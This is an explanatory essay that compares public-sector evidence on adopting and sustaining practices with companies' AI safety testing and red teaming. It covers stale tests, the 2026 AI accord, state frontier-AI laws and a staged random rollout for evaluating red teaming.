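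Most of the statistical evidence was weak. Many studies used a narrow measure of what makes an organisation public and ignored other possible causes. For instance, a large hospital might have more rules than a small company because it is large. Boyne concluded that the evidence could understate or overstate the real differences.

Hal Rainey and Barry Bozeman's 2000 review, *Comparing Public and Private Organizations*, found that public managers did not report vaguer goals than business managers did, although almost all scholars agreed that public bodies have them. Public managers did report much tighter rules on hiring and purchasing. More recent studies have found further differences, including less autonomy for public managers.

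Companies do not seem to adopt proven practices more readily than government bodies. DellaVigna and colleagues list adoption rates from three company studies: 0% for the car-rental discounts, 14% for the new way of cutting footballs, and 46% for the management practices in Indian textile plants, some of which the plants had used before the trial. The rates they list for government bodies range from 27% to 54%. The studies measured things too different to show which sector does better, but they give no reason to expect companies to find adoption easy.

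Because the label "public" or "private" is a poor guide to whether a finding applies to a particular company, readers can judge better by identifying the condition the finding depends on and checking whether the company meets it.

### Where companies have an advantage

American cities usually kept changes to letters they already sent but dropped new letters. This finding depends on someone having to restart the new practice each time. A company can remove that condition for an automated test by adding the test to every team's release gate, so that it runs without anyone starting it.

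DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that if cities had adopted every nudge that worked in their trials, the targeted outcomes would have improved by an average of 2.70 percentage points. The cities' actual choices produced a gain of 0.89 points, and nearly all of the shortfall came from trials of new messages.

But an existing routine protects a practice only while the routine lasts. A city may send the same tax letter every year for decades, whereas a software company may replace its whole release system. An engineer moving hundreds of checks to the new system could easily leave out a slow one whose purpose nobody remembers. Each safety test in the release gate therefore needs an owner who will notice if it disappears.

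Companies also have an advantage in enforcing mandates. Ontario's reporting requirement got surgical checklists into every hospital without a clear fall in deaths, possibly because many teams only ticked the boxes. That explanation depends on the ministry being unable to see how teams used the checklists, since it relied on hospitals' own reports. Companies can often check their own records to see how staff carry out a practice.

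At Microsoft, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had a list of every engineer who could have used the new coding agent, and logs of who did. They could therefore distinguish engineers who had not used it from those whose use left no trace, which studies of public code collections cannot do.

The invented firm's logs could similarly record which version of a product each automated test ran on, and whether the team released it despite a failed test. A mandate for automated tests should therefore produce more real use than Ontario's did. For red teaming, the logs might record that a specialist spent 60 hours in the refund system, but not whether the specialist tried anything a competent fraudster would try. The firm would still need observers or repeat tests to learn that.

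Managers can end a practice by order as quickly as they can start one. Microsoft, for example, gave most of its Claude Code users about a month's notice to stop using the tool. City departments seldom decided to abolish a nudge, but a company cutting costs might well decide to abolish red teaming.

**Peer influence** is harder to judge. Michigan's intensive care units joined the catheter programme partly because other units were joining. This kind of influence depends on people seeing what their peers do and expecting to gain from copying it. Companies can easily meet the first condition by posting every team's record on an internal web page. The second is less certain for safety work, because colleagues seldom see its benefits.

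Murphy-Hill and colleagues also drew on 609 survey responses from people who had attended an internal event about coding agents. Some said they used the agents to make tools and documents for their whole team, and the researchers suggest that sharing such work may encourage colleagues to take up the agents. The invented firm could try something similar with red teaming. When the specialists find a new attack on the chatbot, they could turn it into a test that any other team can run in a minute, so that neighbouring teams also benefit from the chatbot team's delay.

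### Where companies are harder ground

City employees whose departments had dropped a promising nudge said they most needed decision-makers to make it a priority. A leader's attention helps if the leader controls the necessary time and money and stays interested. A chief executive usually controls both, and can often hire specialists without following the rules that public managers complain about.

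Competition makes leaders' interest less reliable. Suppose a rival launches a chatbot that can approve refunds, and the invented firm's chief executive brings its own launch forward by three weeks. The firm can meet the new date only by skipping the specialists' visit "just this once". A city faces less of this pressure, because it does not lose residents to another city if it sends out a letter about unpaid fines two weeks late. A company is therefore likely to need leaders' support at least as much as a city does.

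DellaVigna and colleagues found that cities certified for using data well adopted 30% of nudges, compared with 24% for other cities. Larger cities adopted 32% and smaller ones 22%. These differences are small compared with the gap between nudges in existing messages and nudges in new ones, so a reputation for being well run does not adequately make up for the lack of an existing message.

The evidence on staff turnover is mixed. Indian factories lost many practices after a new plant manager arrived, while American cities showed no clear effect when the original staff left. This may be because the cities' reworded letters can go out whether or not a new manager believes in them, while the factories' daily meetings about faulty cloth happen only if a manager makes time for them. If so, turnover should do little harm to an automated test and much more to red teaming.

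Reorganisation can do more damage than losing one manager. It may abolish the department that paid for the specialists, or merge two teams that each assume the other is booking them. The invented firm could reduce this risk by keeping a register that names, for every product, the person who arranges red teaming and the budget that pays for it. No reorganisation would be complete until someone had filled in both.

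Pilots run by experts can lose some of their effect when less experienced people take over, and this problem may be worse in a fast-moving firm. It arises when skill makes a difference and skilled people are scarce at larger scale, as in red teaming. Red-teaming skills can also become outdated, since a specialist who knew how to trick last year's chatbot into giving abusive answers may know little about attacking an AI system that moves money. The firm would have to keep training its experts even if none of them left. An automated test avoids most of this as long as people only have to run it, because every team gets the same software.

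Hospital staff also have the advantage of seeing some of the results of their safety work. An intensive care unit that prevents catheter infections sees its infection rate fall, while a product team may never hear about a fraud it prevented. Safety work may therefore sustain itself less well in companies than hospital findings suggest, unless companies send reports of customer harm back to the teams responsible.

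### When a test goes stale

A catheter works in much the same way throughout a two-year hospital programme, whereas the invented firm releases new versions monthly. Some companies move faster. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that pace, a company would release about 25 models during a ten-month rollout of a safety practice.

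A safety test can lose its value in several ways. Models may improve until they all pass, and the test then no longer helps anyone choose between them. Developers may have trained a model on examples very like those in the test, so passing is weak evidence of how the model handles other requests. A product may also gain a new ability, such as making payments, that the test does not cover.

Suppose the firm starts with 100 useful automated tests and a tenth of those still useful go stale each month. After a year the number left would be:

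100 × 0.9<sup>12</sup> ≈ 28

All 100 tests would probably still be running. Inertia keeps useless tests in the release gate as well as good ones, so a follow-up that counted surviving tests would show complete success. The firm could get a better measure by planting known flaws in a copy of the latest product, including its newest features, and counting how many the tests catch.

It follows that the firm should spread the ability to renew its tests along with the tests themselves. That ability consists mainly of people and rules:

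- specialists who look for new kinds of flaw
- engineers who turn those flaws into tests
- a rule that triggers a review when a product gets a new model or a new power, or when a customer reports a serious flaw
- someone outside the product team who decides which old tests to remove

The last rule matters because a team might otherwise call a test outdated when its product keeps failing it.

Renewal takes less work if teams share tests. In the example, the firm must write ten new tests a month to keep 100 useful ones. If each takes a day, that is ten days a month, or about half of one engineer's time. If all 40 teams maintained their own sets of 100, they would need 400 days a month, or about 20 engineers. Some tests have to be specific to a product, so the actual workload would fall somewhere in between.

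Changing the tests makes it harder to compare versions of a product. If a product's score falls from 95% to 85% after the firm replaces half of its tests, the product may have become worse or the new tests may be harder. The firm could keep 20 tests fixed for a year, and run both the old and new sets on the same version whenever it makes a large change to the tests.

A software company can install a finished test everywhere much faster than a health service can. But renewing the tests takes skilled people, steady funding and managers who remember why the work matters, so the public-sector findings about expertise, attention and turnover still apply to renewal.

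### Outside deadlines

Some AI companies now have to meet safety deadlines set by governments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. Under its four layers, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, companies are to monitor their models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a White House statement of 3 December that added dates.

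Three states have passed laws for developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, with a starting date of January 2026, according to New York Law Journal (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). CIO Dive reports that large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of learning of them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

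Illinois followed in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the state's law as the first in the United States to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the California and New York laws, which rely on documents that developers write about themselves.

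| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect |
| 31 December 2026 | Companies in the accord are to have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and to announce how they will introduce internal controls |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Companies in the accord are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance |
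| 1 January 2028 | Yearly audits begin in Illinois |

A company could meet the accord's dates without changing any release. It had 28 days from the December statement to form a team and hire an auditor, and both are easier to arrange than good testing. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had promised to, so a company that meets every deadline may be doing what it would have done anyway.

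The accord also lacks means of enforcement. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it sets no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise it and has no detailed standards for what auditors must test. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a writer whose team negotiated binding security agreements for the US government objects that the signatories say they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. Nobody could prove that they had broken such a statement.

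The accord could still affect practice. A board committee that regularly receives an auditor's report might give safety staff the attention from leaders that the city employees wanted. A yearly audit could also become routine, which would make it harder to drop. Outside pressure may increase too. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that in October the task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the group was considering how the government could verify companies' safety claims for itself.

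The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further in checking what companies do. The version the state Senate passed requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Auditors may have no financial interest in the developer they audit, and their pay may not depend on their findings. They can see unredacted documents, and they must assess the developer's internal controls and report any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer must publish the report with appropriate redactions.

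Such an audit should be good at finding policy-practice decoupling. If a developer promises in its framework to give every new model specialist testing but skips half of them, the auditor can compare the promise with the records. Means-ends decoupling would be harder to catch, because the audit checks compliance. A developer can faithfully carry out a test that finds nothing, and has some reason to promise only what it can easily deliver. Publishing the framework may limit this, since outside experts can criticise it if it is weak.

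The bill partly allows for the pace of change. A developer has to review its framework only once a year, and in that time a company releasing four models every seven weeks would release about 30. But the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and its framework must cover what triggers an update. The bill does not specify the tests. The National Law Review article supports leaving such technical details out of regulation because they could quickly become obsolete.

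None of this would do much for the invented firm's customers. The Illinois bill's audit requirement covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so a firm that builds its products on another company's model would probably fall outside it. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An audit of the firm's supplier could find no problems even if strangers were approving their own refunds at the firm.

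It is too early to know how the New York and Illinois laws will work in practice. When the first audits appear, the best evidence that a developer actually uses its safety practices would be releases it delayed or changed because of test results. The number of policies, teams and meetings would be much weaker evidence.

### A staged random rollout

The invented firm can test whether findings from hospitals and cities apply to it. It cannot staff all 37 remaining teams at once, so it can use a lottery to decide which ones wait. Researchers call this design a stepped-wedge trial. The firm would divide the teams into three waves of nine and one of ten. The first wave would start after two months, and another would follow every two months.

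Each team that starts would get the arrangement the firm intends to keep, with automated tests on every release and specialists for the riskiest ones. The firm should test products that could do severe harm, such as the refund system, at once instead of making them wait eight months for a lottery. It should leave these products out of the comparison. For simplicity, the figures here assume all 37 teams take part.

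Two independent testers, who do no other red teaming for the firm, would then spend a week examining each release in a random sample. They would do this after the team has finished its own tests and repairs but before customers get the product. Nobody would tell them whether the team had started red teaming.

| Months | Teams that have started | Teams still waiting | Checks on teams that have started | Checks on waiting teams |
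|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 37 | 0 | 8 |
| 3–4 | 9 | 28 | 2 | 6 |
| 5–6 | 18 | 19 | 4 | 4 |
| 7–8 | 27 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 9–10 | 37 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

These 40 checks would take 80 weeks of work, which two people could do in ten months. The testers must report any serious flaw so that the team can fix it. That could also improve the team's later releases, so the firm should spread the checks out, giving nearly every team just one.

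#### Why the firm should count missed flaws

The pilot counted the flaws that the specialists found, but the same count would be misleading here. Suppose the chatbot has ten serious flaws and its testers find eight, while a travel-booking product has three and its testers find them all. The chatbot team has the higher count, but two serious flaws reach its customers and none reach the travel product's customers. Teams still waiting for red teaming would also report few flaws because nobody had looked for them, so red teaming would seem to make products worse.

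The independent testers count the flaws that remain when a team thinks it has finished, which is closer to what customers will experience. They will also miss some flaws, but the comparison is still fair as long as they search equally hard in both groups.

The firm should compare teams in the same months. Suppose the testers find an average of six missed flaws per release in months 1–2. In months 5–6, they find an average of three in teams that have started red teaming and five in teams still waiting. Because the waiting teams also improved by one flaw, the better estimate of red teaming's effect is a reduction of two flaws per release, not three.

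With so few checks, even that estimate would be rough. If the number of missed flaws varies between releases with a standard deviation of 3, the margin of error in months 5–6 would be about four flaws. Combining all the months in which some teams had started and others were waiting would reduce it to about 2.6. A difference of two flaws could still be due to chance, though a difference of four probably would not be. To reduce the margin to one flaw, the firm would need to check roughly 170 of the 222 releases in those six months. Before the rollout, it should decide how large an effect would justify the cost, and then whether it can carry out enough checks to detect it.

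#### Shared staff and changing models

Teams in one company are less separate than hospitals. A specialist who has tested a first-wave product may mention a new attack to a friend in a waiting team, or an engineer may fix a flaw in code that both teams use. The waiting team then improves before its own red teaming begins, so comparing the two teams underestimates the benefit of red teaming. The firm can limit this by putting teams that share code or staff in the same wave, though it would then have fewer independent groups to compare.

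Shared specialists can also distort the result in the other direction. They serve nine teams in month 3 and all 37 by month 9. If the firm has not hired enough of them, the first wave will get better service than any team will get later, and its results will be too optimistic, like those of many pilots. The firm should record the hours specialists spend on each release and check whether results get worse as more teams start.

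Model changes can also mislead the invented firm. If the keenest teams switch to a new model first, the firm may mistake the effect of the model for the effect of red teaming. If all 37 teams switch on the same day, comparisons within the same month remain fair, although red teaming may be more or less useful with the new model. Murphy-Hill and colleagues avoided a similar mistake at Microsoft by ending their study before the company moved engineers from Claude Code to Copilot CLI. Otherwise, engineers who were told to switch would have looked like engineers who had chosen Copilot CLI. The firm should record which model each release uses and, where possible, switch all its teams together.

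The lottery could also help test some of the borrowed findings. By chance, some waiting teams will have several close colleagues in the first wave and others will have none. The firm could compare how often these two groups ask to start early, matching teams by their total number of close colleagues. If those with colleagues in the first wave ask more often, peer influence is a likely cause, which Microsoft's usage records could not establish. The firm could also keep checking a few releases after month 10 to see whether teams with new leads start missing more flaws, as the findings from the Indian factories would suggest.

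All of this depends on the chief executive not starting the waiting teams early. If the firm starts every team in month 4 in response to a customer, a regulator or a rival's announcement, it will lose most of the comparison between teams that have started and teams that are still waiting, much as a minister undermined the English trial of individual budgets by announcing the national policy early.
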